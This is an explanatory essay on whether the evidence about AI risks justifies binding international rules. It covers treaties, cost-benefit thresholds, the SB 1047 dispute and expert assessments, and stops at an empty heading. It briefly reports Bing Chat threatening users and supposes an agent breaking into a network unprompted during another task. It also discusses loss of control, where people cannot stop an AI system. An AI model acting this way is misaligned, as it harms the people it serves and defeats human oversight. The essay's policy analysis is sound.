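# Is there enough evidence about AI risks to justify binding international rules?

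## What the dispute is about

Governments and researchers disagree about whether there is enough evidence about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to justify legally binding international rules. Some want a treaty soon because they fear that the worst harms could arrive before anyone has measured them well. Others want better evidence first, or doubt that a treaty would help, whatever the evidence shows. The technology has spread fast. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading models, so a treaty would mainly affect a few firms in two countries.

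### Binding rules and voluntary commitments

A binding international rule is an obligation under international law that a state accepts and that other states can hold it to. It usually takes the form of a treaty. A government normally signs the treaty first to signal support for the text and ratifies it later, often after a vote in parliament. By ratifying, the state agrees to take on the obligations, though many treaties enter into force only after a minimum number of states have ratified them. Once the treaty is in force, a state that has ratified it and then breaks it violates international law. The other parties can demand that it stop and make amends, and they can go to a court or tribunal if the states involved have agreed to one. There is no world police force to enforce treaties, so a binding rule may still go unenforced. A binding rule also doesn't have to be strict, since a duty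 to report accidents is as binding as a ban.

A voluntary commitment is a declaration, code or pledge that carries no legal consequence for whoever breaks it. One example is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the President of the Republic of Finland (2026) published on 21 September. The Finnish list of signatories includes leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission, but nobody from the United States or China. (Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, possibly because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.) The signatories call for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" of models and ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. No signatory breaks international law if the testing never happens, because the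 call asks for a rule that others would still have to make.

Company pledges have the same weakness. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing risks as their models become more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes such risk management as still largely voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law. Some developers hold back models that cross a risk threshold, but the UN panel points out that developers define those thresholds themselves and nobody outside verifies them.

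### The rules that exist

The closest thing to a binding international rule on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council, a 46-member organisation separate from the European Union (EU), calls it the first legally binding international treaty aimed at making the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2026). It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and Eunews (2024) listed ten first signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, but China has not signed.

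The Council of Europe convention is not in force. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. According to the Council of Europe, five signatories must ratify the convention, including at least three Council of Europe member states, and it takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. The EU counts towards the five but is not a member state, so at least four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states.

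Entry into force would leave a good deal open even so. Companies build most advanced models (the UN panel puts the private sector's share of notable models in 2025 at 91%), and the convention gives each party a choice about how to deal with private actors. Three parties have already declared how they will use it:

- Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors directly.
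- The EU will apply them through its own AI Act.
- Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures".

All three routes are lawful under the same treaty, and a developer could face quite different duties under each.

The EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, is binding law for one bloc. It covers companies that supply or use AI systems in the EU, so an American or Chinese developer that wants European customers has to comply. But the governments of the United States and China have accepted no obligation under it.

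There is no global treaty on general-purpose AI. The UN panel describes dozens of governance instruments across different jurisdictions, some of which contradict each other, with no shared mechanism for managing risk and no comparable testing standards.

### The technology and its risks

General-purpose AI means AI models that can perform, or be adapted to perform, many different tasks, such as writing text, producing images, writing software and operating a computer. A program that only screens retinal scans for disease is task-specific AI instead. The boundary is fairly loose. Bengio and colleagues count models that predict the structure of biological molecules as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt them to other problems, such as designing new peptides.

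A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps the number of developers small. Because more capable models keep appearing, a treaty that named today's frontier models would soon apply to ordinary ones and miss the new ones. Any lasting rule has to define the models it covers some other way, for instance by what they can do.

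Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into three groups. Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, through fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Malfunction covers systems that fail or act against the wishes of the people responsible for them. It ranges from everyday errors, such as invented facts and faulty code, to loss of control, where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. (Bengio and colleagues define loss of control more narrowly, as a case with no clear path to regaining control.) The third group is harm to society at large, which can follow from widespread use even without misuse or malfunction. Their main examples are lost jobs and weakened critical thinking. They call such harms "systemic risks", but the EU AI Act uses that term for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

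The same damage can belong to different groups of risk, depending on its cause. Suppose an AI agent, meaning a system that plans and acts with little supervision, breaks into a company's network. If a criminal told it to, that is misuse, and a rule might restrict who gets access to the model. If it broke in unprompted while working on another task, that is malfunction, and the rule would have to address how the developer trains and contains its systems. Evidence about criminals' use of agents does not establish how often agents break into networks unprompted.

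The UN panel's list is wider and includes damage to human rights and the environment, and the concentration of power in a few firms and countries. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out topics such as bias, privacy and copyright. People who disagree about "AI risk" may therefore have different risks in mind.

### The evidence dilemma

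Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in deciding when to make rules about AI. Policymakers who act early, on weak evidence, may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious damage. The UN panel used the same term in July 2026 but emphasized the risk of delay, saying that policymakers need evidence to decide, yet "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late". Someone who read only the panel's version could take it for an argument to act now, but neither group recommends a treaty or any other particular policy. Their agreement is also less independent than it looks, since the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the first group and co-chairs the UN panel.

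The delay matters because AI systems can improve considerably while a treaty awaits ratification. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. The Council of Europe's convention was first ratified 20 months after it opened for signature. At that pace, the tasks would have become roughly 7 to 32 times longer over those 20 months. The ability to complete longer tasks does not necessarily make a system more dangerous, and the trend might have slowed. But if negotiators wait for a settled picture of what AI can do, developers will already have replaced the systems it describes.

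The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It points to harder and more realistic tests, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release. All of these could provide evidence sooner, but not about systems that nobody has built yet.

### Four questions in one

"Is there enough evidence for binding international rules?" runs together four questions, and each needs evidence of its own.

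1. Is the hazard real? There has to be a way in which AI could cause the harm, and some sign that it can happen outside a thought experiment.
2. How large is it? This depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how many people it would reach. The answers can come apart: Bengio and colleagues regard AI-generated scams and non-consensual intimate imagery as well documented, but find little systematic data on how common or how severe they are.
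3. Would a rule reduce it? A large hazard may be out of a rule's reach. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them, so a later ban would leave the existing copies in circulation.
4. Must the rule be international and binding? National law might be enough, and so might a voluntary agreement that the main developers actually keep.

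A person can be quite sure that an AI hazard is real and still see no need for a treaty. For example, chatbots sometimes present invented facts with confidence, and the UN panel cites a report that one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness. A health minister might conclude that bad medical advice will harm patients and that a rule would help. But because the patients live in the minister's country and the company offers its product there, national law can require testing and warnings and make the company liable for injuries. The minister's patients are no worse off if a neighbouring country does nothing.

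The argument for an international rule is stronger for a model that helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen than for one that gives medical advice. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that kind of help. If one country lets a developer publish such a model's weights, people everywhere can download it, and an outbreak would not stop at the border, so national law protects much less. The argument still depends on how large the risk is and whether a rule would work.

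The minister's position also has a weakness. The panel warns that most countries lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models, and depend on systems they cannot inspect or audit. A national regulator might therefore have all the legal powers it needs but be unable to check the product. That is a good reason for countries to share testing, though it is less clear whether they would need a treaty to do so.

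### From Bletchley to New York

Most international meetings on AI since 2023 have produced declarations, reports and discussion. The United Nations (2026) describes the newest forum, its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as a platform for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share practices. The Dialogue does not negotiate treaties. Officials intend it to complement existing initiatives, and its mandate excludes military AI, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

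- November 2023: The United Kingdom hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Governments issue the Bletchley Declaration and start the work that becomes the International AI Safety Report.
- May 2024: A second summit meets in Seoul.
- September 2024: The Council of Europe opens its convention for signature. At the UN's Summit of the Future, governments adopt the Global Digital Compact, which includes a commitment to hold a global dialogue on AI.
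- February 2025: The summit series moves to Paris. Canada and Japan sign the convention.
- 2025: The UN General Assembly establishes the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in resolution 79/325.
- September 2025: Former heads of state, Nobel laureates and others ask governments to agree on limits that no AI may cross by the end of 2026, in the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025). As of early December 2026, governments have not done so.
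- February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit, and the second International AI Safety Report appears.
- May 2026: The EU ratifies the convention.
- July 2026: The UN panel publishes its preliminary report on the 1st, and the Global Dialogue holds its first session in Geneva on the 6th and 7th. The Global Network Initiative, in *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, gives the attendance as 2,200 people from over 100 countries. The co-chairs' summary, which UN ODET, the UN's digital technology office, published as *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, names four areas of emerging convergence: AI's promise and its wider implications, the divides between countries, human rights and child protection, and the need for cooperation. Binding rules are not among them.
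- September 2026: Leaders issue the call for control of frontier models.
- May 2027: The Global Dialogue meets for its second session, in New York, with the panel's next annual report before it.

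## How much evidence a rule needs

The evidence dilemma involves two possible mistakes. Governments might adopt a rule against a harm that would never have happened, or fail to adopt one against a harm that does happen. Better evidence makes both mistakes rarer, but a government that insists on strong evidence before it acts will miss more of the real harms. The standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence must be to justify a rule, should therefore depend on how bad each mistake would be.

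### A simple test

Let p be the chance that the hazard is real, B the loss that the rule would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the rule. On average, the rule pays if

p × B > C

Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule costs $50 billion and would prevent $2,000 billion in losses if the hazard is real. The rule breaks even when p, the chance that the hazard is real, is 50 ÷ 2,000, or 2.5%. A government that puts the chance at 10% should therefore adopt the rule, even though it thinks the hazard probably isn't real. New evidence would change that decision only if it pushed the estimate below 2.5%, so a study that halved it to 5% would not be a reason to drop the rule.

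B is usually less than the total damage the hazard could do, because few rules would prevent all of it. B is smaller still for a treaty, which can prevent only the losses that national laws and voluntary commitments would not. If those laws and commitments already prevented three quarters of the $2,000 billion in damage, the treaty could prevent at most $500 billion, and the threshold would rise to 10%. So anyone who doubts that a treaty would work, or would add much to national law, should also want stronger evidence that the hazard is real.

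C includes paperwork, the benefits people lose when a product arrives late or never, and any new danger the rule creates. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, gives the example of chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant gases that governments phased out to protect the ozone layer. Some substitutes proved toxic to laboratory animals, and some cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. The phase-out may still have been well worth it, but these drawbacks count toward C.

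The test also treats a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion. Many people would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe, and nobody has a good way to put a price on human extinction. The test's threshold is therefore probably too high for catastrophic risks.

### What waiting costs

Governments can usually wait for better evidence before deciding on a rule, but they may lose some of the rule's benefit by waiting. Suppose that a year's delay would reveal whether the hazard is real but would reduce the benefit by a share d, because some of the damage would happen during that year or become impossible to prevent.

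- Acting now is worth p × B − C.
- Waiting is worth p × ((1 − d) × B − C), because the government pays for the rule only if the hazard turns out to be real.

Subtracting one from the other shows that acting now wins when

p × d × B > (1 − p) × C

The left side is the expected loss from acting late, and the right side is the expected saving from avoiding a needless rule. The formula holds as long as a rule adopted late would still be worth its cost. With the same figures as before and p at 10%, the left side is $200 billion × d and the right side is $45 billion, so acting now is better if d exceeds 22.5%.

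| Chance that the hazard is real (p) | Share of the benefit that a year's delay must forfeit before acting now wins (d) |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 5% | 47.5% |
| 10% | 22.5% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 2.5% |

Waiting is therefore much easier to defend than never acting. At 10% the rule passes the simple test comfortably, but the government should still wait a year if the delay would reduce the benefit by less than 22.5%.

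That conclusion depends heavily on learning the answer within the year. If the chance of learning the truth were only one in three, and the government would adopt the rule anyway after a year without news, the 22.5% would fall to 7.5%. People who want to wait for evidence should say what they expect to learn and by when.

The ease of repeal matters as much. If the government could adopt the rule now and repeal it after a year if the hazard proved unreal, a needless rule would cost $10 billion instead of $50 billion, and acting now would be the better choice once d passed 4.5%. A national regulator can often repeal a rule on its own, but the parties to a treaty have to negotiate a change or withdraw one by one, so a needless treaty could last for years. Negotiators can reduce that problem by including an expiry date or a scheduled review, but states that find the treaty inconvenient could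 then let it lapse even if the hazard were real.

Some of the things a rule might prevent are also hard to undo. Economists have studied this problem since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wilderness that nobody could later restore. As Kaivanto recounts, they found that an irreversible step carries a loss that is easy to overlook, the chance to decide later with better information. Publishing a model's weights is such a step. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) find that the best policy in their economic model has two stages. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and limited testing, then uses the test results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. This policy can work for a service that runs on a company's own computers, but not for published weights, because they can't be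 withdrawn.

### When nobody knows the numbers

For the gravest AI risks, all four inputs are uncertain. Experts disagree widely about p, and no one has observed the disaster needed to measure B. C depends on the benefits of systems that don't exist yet. The share lost by waiting, d, depends on how fast those systems arrive and how the damage spreads. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) uses pandemic research to argue that the harm from delay often multiplies while the burden of early action often only adds up, so that delay can be "orders of magnitude costlier than early intervention". This seems right for an engineered pathogen but is less obvious for job losses, which a government can partly compensate for afterwards.

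A regulator can sometimes decide without knowing p. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) imagines a rule that costs $100 million and has benefits of somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can say where in that range the benefits fall, but even the lowest figure exceeds the cost. The method fails when the range is too wide. If a technology might do anywhere from no harm to $900 billion of harm, and might bring anywhere from no benefit to $900 billion of benefit, comparing the two doesn't show whether to regulate it. Sunstein suspects that AI may be such a case, and doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

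Even then, the arithmetic is useful because it shows what rejecting the rule implies. Someone who accepts the $50 billion and $2,000 billion figures but would never adopt the rule must think the hazard is less than 2.5% likely. That is a fairly confident claim about something so poorly understood, and it needs evidence too.

Kaivanto adds the quality of the science to the calculation. The regulator compares the harm from a needless rule with the harm from a missed hazard, weighting each by its likelihood. If the needless rule would do far less harm, the regulator should act, whatever the next study is likely to find. If it would do far more, the regulator should let the technology go ahead. In between, the regulator should wait and monitor. This middle range shrinks as the science gets weaker, and it vanishes if studies cannot distinguish a harmful technology from a harmless one. Kaivanto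 uses this to explain why debates about AI become polarized. People who don't trust the research fall back on their own view of how harmful each mistake would be, so some call for no restrictions and others for a shutdown.

### The dispute over SB 1047

Californians argued about the standard of proof in 2024 over SB 1047, a state bill on frontier AI models. According to Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, the bill would have required companies to write and follow safety commitments but let them decide the content. Such a commitment typically requires the company to have certain protections in place if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability.

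Opponents said there was too little evidence. Several members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren, wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, said the bill's scenarios had "no basis in reality", according to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted new rules to wait until people understood the marginal risk, meaning the danger AI poses beyond that of existing computer systems.

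Transformer conceded that nobody had yet seen AI help an amateur build a bioweapon. But such a law is meant to prevent that from ever happening, so it can't depend on proof that it already has. Newsom had said much the same, that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". The two sides therefore agreed on principle more than they seemed to. They disagreed about which warning signs, short of a disaster, should be enough, and the bill's opponents rarely named any.

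The bill's burden on developers got less attention than it deserved. Until a model crossed one of its developer's own thresholds, the developer mainly had to write a plan and test its models regularly, according to Transformer. A critic could reasonably fear that the state would interpret these duties harshly. But a lack of proof of mass casualties is a much better objection to banning a model than to making a company test it.

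### Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell

The best-developed attack on a high standard of proof came a few months later. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that evidence is indispensable. They argue that a government that demands too much of it before acting will systematically neglect certain risks, because the supply of evidence is biased:

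- Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it.
- Some harms are easier to measure than others. Researchers can readily test whether a model makes openly hostile remarks about a group, but subtler prejudice in its associations is harder to detect, and it persists after training has removed the open kind.
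- New kinds of failure leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth launch. (A vehicle with a one-in-ten chance of failing on each launch would get through nine launches 39% of the time.)
- Industry pays for much of the research. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, cites a study of a few leading universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them.

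Companies also have a legal reason not to investigate the risks of their products. Casper and colleagues quote standard legal advice that engineers should avoid putting safety concerns in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. Without a duty to investigate, companies that study their risks most carefully create the most evidence against themselves.

They compare calls for evidence-based AI policy with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns for more research, and invite readers to guess which quotations come from which debate. The quotations do sound alike, but that doesn't tell us much, because people also ask for more evidence when the evidence really is poor. The comparison is also limited because, as Hiscott points out, some leaders of AI companies publicly stress the dangers of their own products, which tobacco executives did not do. One cynical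 explanation is that they hope to look like the only people able to manage the danger. If so, industry influence could inflate some risks as well as hide others. A biased supply of evidence is a good reason to be less certain about p, but it doesn't show that p is high.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They say that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. They consider the same lack of understanding a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule produces the missing knowledge.

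"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes 15 goals for process rules, most of which are duties to document something. Developers would register frontier models with a government, assess the risks both internally and through an independent party, monitor models after release, and report serious incidents. Other goals would protect whistleblowers and let courts compare developers' safety records. The paper also reports how far seven jurisdictions had progressed toward these goals by February 2025.

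| Jurisdiction | Goals fully met | Goals partly met or only proposed | Goals not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Brazil | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Canada | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |

None of the seven fully required independent risk assessments, which most directly address the problem of companies choosing what to disclose. The count weights all goals equally, so a labelling rule adds as much as an outside inspection.

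The paper answers two objections. One is that 15 duties would be too burdensome, and the paper replies that the largest developers have already promised to do the most demanding ones. The other is that reporting would lead to stricter rules, and the paper replies that this would happen only if the reports persuaded lawmakers. The reply about stricter rules is convincing, but the reply about burden is less convincing for small developers, who have made no such promises. The paper also calls the downside of registration "practically negligible" without estimating it.

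### Who cites evidence to regulators

If industry controlled the evidence, one might expect it to send regulators a very large number of studies. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected 2,664 comments that companies, universities, campaign groups and others had submitted to US federal agencies on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information, and used a language model to extract every source the comments cited.

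Businesses cited fewer sources than other organisations. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical information. They also think the result is in tension with industry's own calls for evidence-based policy.

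The study counts citations, so it can't show whether a source was good or whether a regulator took notice. A company might also describe its own tests without citing anything. Companies can also influence officials in ways the comments don't capture, such as lobbying and testimony to Congress. Still, the finding fits poorly with the simplest version of the biased-supply argument, in which industry floods the process with studies. It fits better with companies keeping their evidence to themselves.

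Regulators also can't rely on peer review as a sign of quality, because 41.9% of the citations to research articles were to preprints, which had not been peer reviewed when the comment citing them was submitted. The share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. A government that accepted only peer-reviewed work would discard a large part of the research that everyone in the debate uses, including its critics.

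### What counts as evidence

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to advise the state on AI rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was the result, published in June 2025. It takes no position on any particular bill, but it argues that evidence includes more than observed harm and that policymakers should also use simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies. For example, it notes that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode.

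Their historical cases show the harm that delay can do. The designers of the early internet built it for a small community whose members trusted each other. In 1988 a student's experimental program, the Morris worm, got out of control and compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. Governments prosecuted the student but left the underlying weaknesses in place. By the time the internet had become a commercial network, those weaknesses were very hard to remove, so d, in the terms used above, was large.

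Studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s. Tobacco companies confirmed the link in their own research but hid this and stressed the uncertainty in public. The first US federal warning, a single cautious line on the packet, came in 1966. Energy companies did something similar with their climate research. From such cases, Bommasani and colleagues draw the lesson "trust but verify", which means using what companies know but making them disclose it and having outsiders check it.

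These cases are limited as evidence for early rules because the danger was real in all three. Histories of ignored warnings show how bad a missed hazard can be, but not how often warnings are right. A fair sample would include false alarms. Sunstein supplies two candidates, nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Philosophers once offered both as model cases for strict precaution, and he thinks these examples now look "badly out of date".

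The California report is closer to Casper and colleagues' position than the public argument suggests. It recommends disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, all of which are among Casper and colleagues' 15 goals. Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li, who both worked on the report, had also signed a 2024 article that asked for a high standard of proof for "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues criticise that article for being vague and for not disclosing some authors' ties to industry, but they accept that weak evidence can justify postponing such policy. The remaining dispute is mainly about how much evidence a restrictive rule needs.

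### The precautionary principle

People who want early rules often appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should guard against serious harm before science has proved it. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It says that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states shall not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The declaration isn't a treaty, and Principle 15 concerns the environment. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* uses the precautionary principle to argue that states have an international obligation to regulate AI.

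Some versions of the precautionary principle are much stricter than Rio's. In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists issued the Wingspread Statement, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a risky activity. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of US state policy, describes this approach as requiring promoters to show that AI's benefits justify its spread, instead of managing its harms after people have adopted it. The most extreme version forbids an activity until science shows that it will cause no damage, which no developer could show for AI or anything else. Kaivanto notes that this standard is stricter than the criminal standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt", which corresponds to a probability above 99% but below 100%.

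Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong form of the principle gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. If an AI system might help researchers find new medicines but might also help someone make a poison, releasing it could lead to deaths, and so could withholding it. A principle that forbids any step that might cause serious harm would forbid both. Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they look at only some of the risks. They tend to feel the losses from a new technology more keenly than the benefits they would miss without it.

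The objection doesn't apply to the Rio version. Principle 15 only rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for delay, and it covers only serious or irreversible threats and cost-effective measures. A government can follow it and still count the harm that a rule would do. Sunstein himself accepts that "a risk, even a low one, may well be enough" to justify regulation. The Rio version avoids paralysis by requiring less, but it therefore gives governments little guidance. It rejects certainty as too high a standard without setting another, so a government would still need something like the test above to decide.

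The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more specific version of the precautionary principle. As Sunstein explains it, governments should choose the option with the least bad worst case only if the threat is credible, nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people would give up little that they care about by avoiding it. A halt to AI development fails the last condition, since Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would sacrifice "extraordinary gains" in health, safety and wealth. A duty to report dangerous test results comes close to meeting it. The principle can therefore support one rule but not another on the same evidence about the hazard.

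### Reporting duties and bans

Whether there is enough evidence therefore depends on the rule. An evidence-generating rule requires testing, disclosure or reporting. A restrictive rule forbids, limits or delays building or releasing a system. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a duty to report serious incidents would cost $0.5 billion and, if the hazard is real, prevent $50 billion of losses, because some reports would lead companies to fix a fault in time. Its expected benefit would exceed its cost if the hazard were more than 1% likely. A ban on building certain models might prevent the full $2,000 billion of losses but cost $800 billion in lost benefits, which gives a threshold of 40%. A government that believed the chance was 10% should require the reports and reject the ban.

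The reports could also help a government find out in time that the $50 billion rule is needless, a benefit these figures leave out. A government might be waiting to decide on the rule and plan to adopt it if it learns nothing. At p = 10%, the rule has a 90% chance of being needless. If the reports raised the chance of finding this out in time by ten percentage points, they would save $4.5 billion on average (10% × 90% × $50 billion), nine times the cost of the duty, even if they never directly prevented an accident.

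The two kinds of rule sometimes overlap. A compulsory safety test produces evidence, but if a developer must wait six months for the result, the test also delays release and needs the stronger justification of a restrictive rule. Reporting duties can have drawbacks too, because detailed reports may reveal trade secrets or show criminals how to misuse a model. A government may also not want rivals to know what its companies' best systems can do. Negotiators could limit what states must share, but each limit would make the reports less useful.

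Even if a reporting duty needs little evidence to justify it, that also doesn't show the duty has to be international. The United States and China can demand reports from their own developers without a treaty, and the EU can make reporting a condition of access to its market. A small country with no frontier developer has neither option. If a company is willing to stay out of that country's market, the country's government may depend on what other governments choose to share, so it has much more to gain from a treaty that requires them to share.

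## What expert assessments, surveys and forecasts say

The test in the last section needs a value for p, the chance that a hazard is real. When a hazard has not yet caused any harm, governments must rely largely on experts for that value. Their judgement is indirect evidence. It is most useful when they know things that others don't and have often been right before, and least useful when they are guessing about machines that nobody has built.

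### Who wrote the two assessments

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report but did not write it. A team of more than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition under Yoshua Bengio, who has final responsibility for the content. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who gave what Bengio and colleagues call "technical feedback only". The nominating countries include China but not the United States. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also reviewed drafts, and the writers decided which comments to accept.

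The UN panel has 40 members from 37 countries. The Secretary-General proposed them, and the General Assembly appointed them by a vote in February 2026. They serve in a personal capacity and do not speak for their governments. Most are scientists, but Maria Ressa, who chairs the panel with Bengio, is a journalist. At a UN briefing on 1 July 2026, Ressa said that the panel had written the report in about a month and a half.

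The members describe the result as a "broad consensus", but nobody has to endorse every point. They affirm only "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably they meant "unanimous"). Ressa went further at the briefing and called the report "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". However, the report is not a reliable lower bound on the danger, because negotiation can remove reassuring claims as well as alarming ones.

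*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) distinguishes collecting evidence from forming a scientific consensus, and offers the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a model for forming consensus. IPCC authors meet repeatedly to argue out their differences. Where they can't agree, they use fixed terms that correspond to ranges of likelihood, and they publish dissenting comments. The UN panel on AI doesn't use such a scale, so a minister who reads its warning that weak risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" can't tell whether the members meant a 1% chance or a 30% chance.

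The two AI assessments have the same chair, and two UN panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The panel also cites that report for several of its main claims.

Both groups avoid recommending policies. Bengio said at the briefing that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that avoiding them makes the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila", and that states would prescribe policies at the Global Dialogue, which does not negotiate treaties.

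In practice, it is hard to keep assessing evidence separate from recommending policy. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that the shift to AI agents "demands action" and that the "most urgent governance shift required" is to regulate how systems are designed to persuade people, not only what they produce. These are effectively recommendations, but they don't specify whether the rules should be binding or international, so neither side of the treaty dispute can claim the scientists' endorsement.

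### Strong and weak evidence

Bengio and colleagues report that there is now robust empirical evidence about harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For risks that may come from future capabilities, they rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Their findings on five risks show how strong the evidence is for each.

| Risk | What Bengio and colleagues found | What remained uncertain |
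|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-associated groups use AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. | Whether attackers or defenders will gain more |
| Manipulation | In experiments, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing. | Whether real-world use, so far not widespread, will grow |
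| Biological and chemical weapons | Models can provide details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. | How far the physical difficulty of making weapons still stops people |
| Loss of control | Systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving at relevant skills, such as working autonomously. | Whether tests before release would reveal dangerous capabilities |
| Job losses | Overall employment had not changed, but demand for early-career workers was falling in some exposed occupations, such as writing. | How large the effects will be |

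Most of the best-documented harms have already happened, but they are not necessarily the worst. A government that acted only on robust evidence would regulate deepfakes well before engineered pathogens, even if it feared the pathogens far more. The findings also become outdated quickly. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, so their conclusion that systems could not yet escape human control applies to models that developers have since replaced with much more capable ones.

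The UN panel had newer evidence, and in cybersecurity it was much stronger. The Firefox browser's developers fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. In April 2026, after they began using advanced AI models to search for flaws, they fixed 423. These figures leave little doubt that the models can find security flaws, but they show a benefit to defenders and don't measure how much damage attackers have done.

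The panel's evidence on jobs is more mixed. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel concludes that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. If so, a country's own labour policy may matter more for jobs than any international agreement.

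Sexualised deepfakes of children come closest to passing the first two parts of the four-part test. The panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images manipulated in this way. The hazard is clearly real, and the estimate gives some idea of its size. Every state can criminalise the practice without a treaty, though it would need other governments' help when the offender or the website is abroad.

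### The UN panel's evidence gaps

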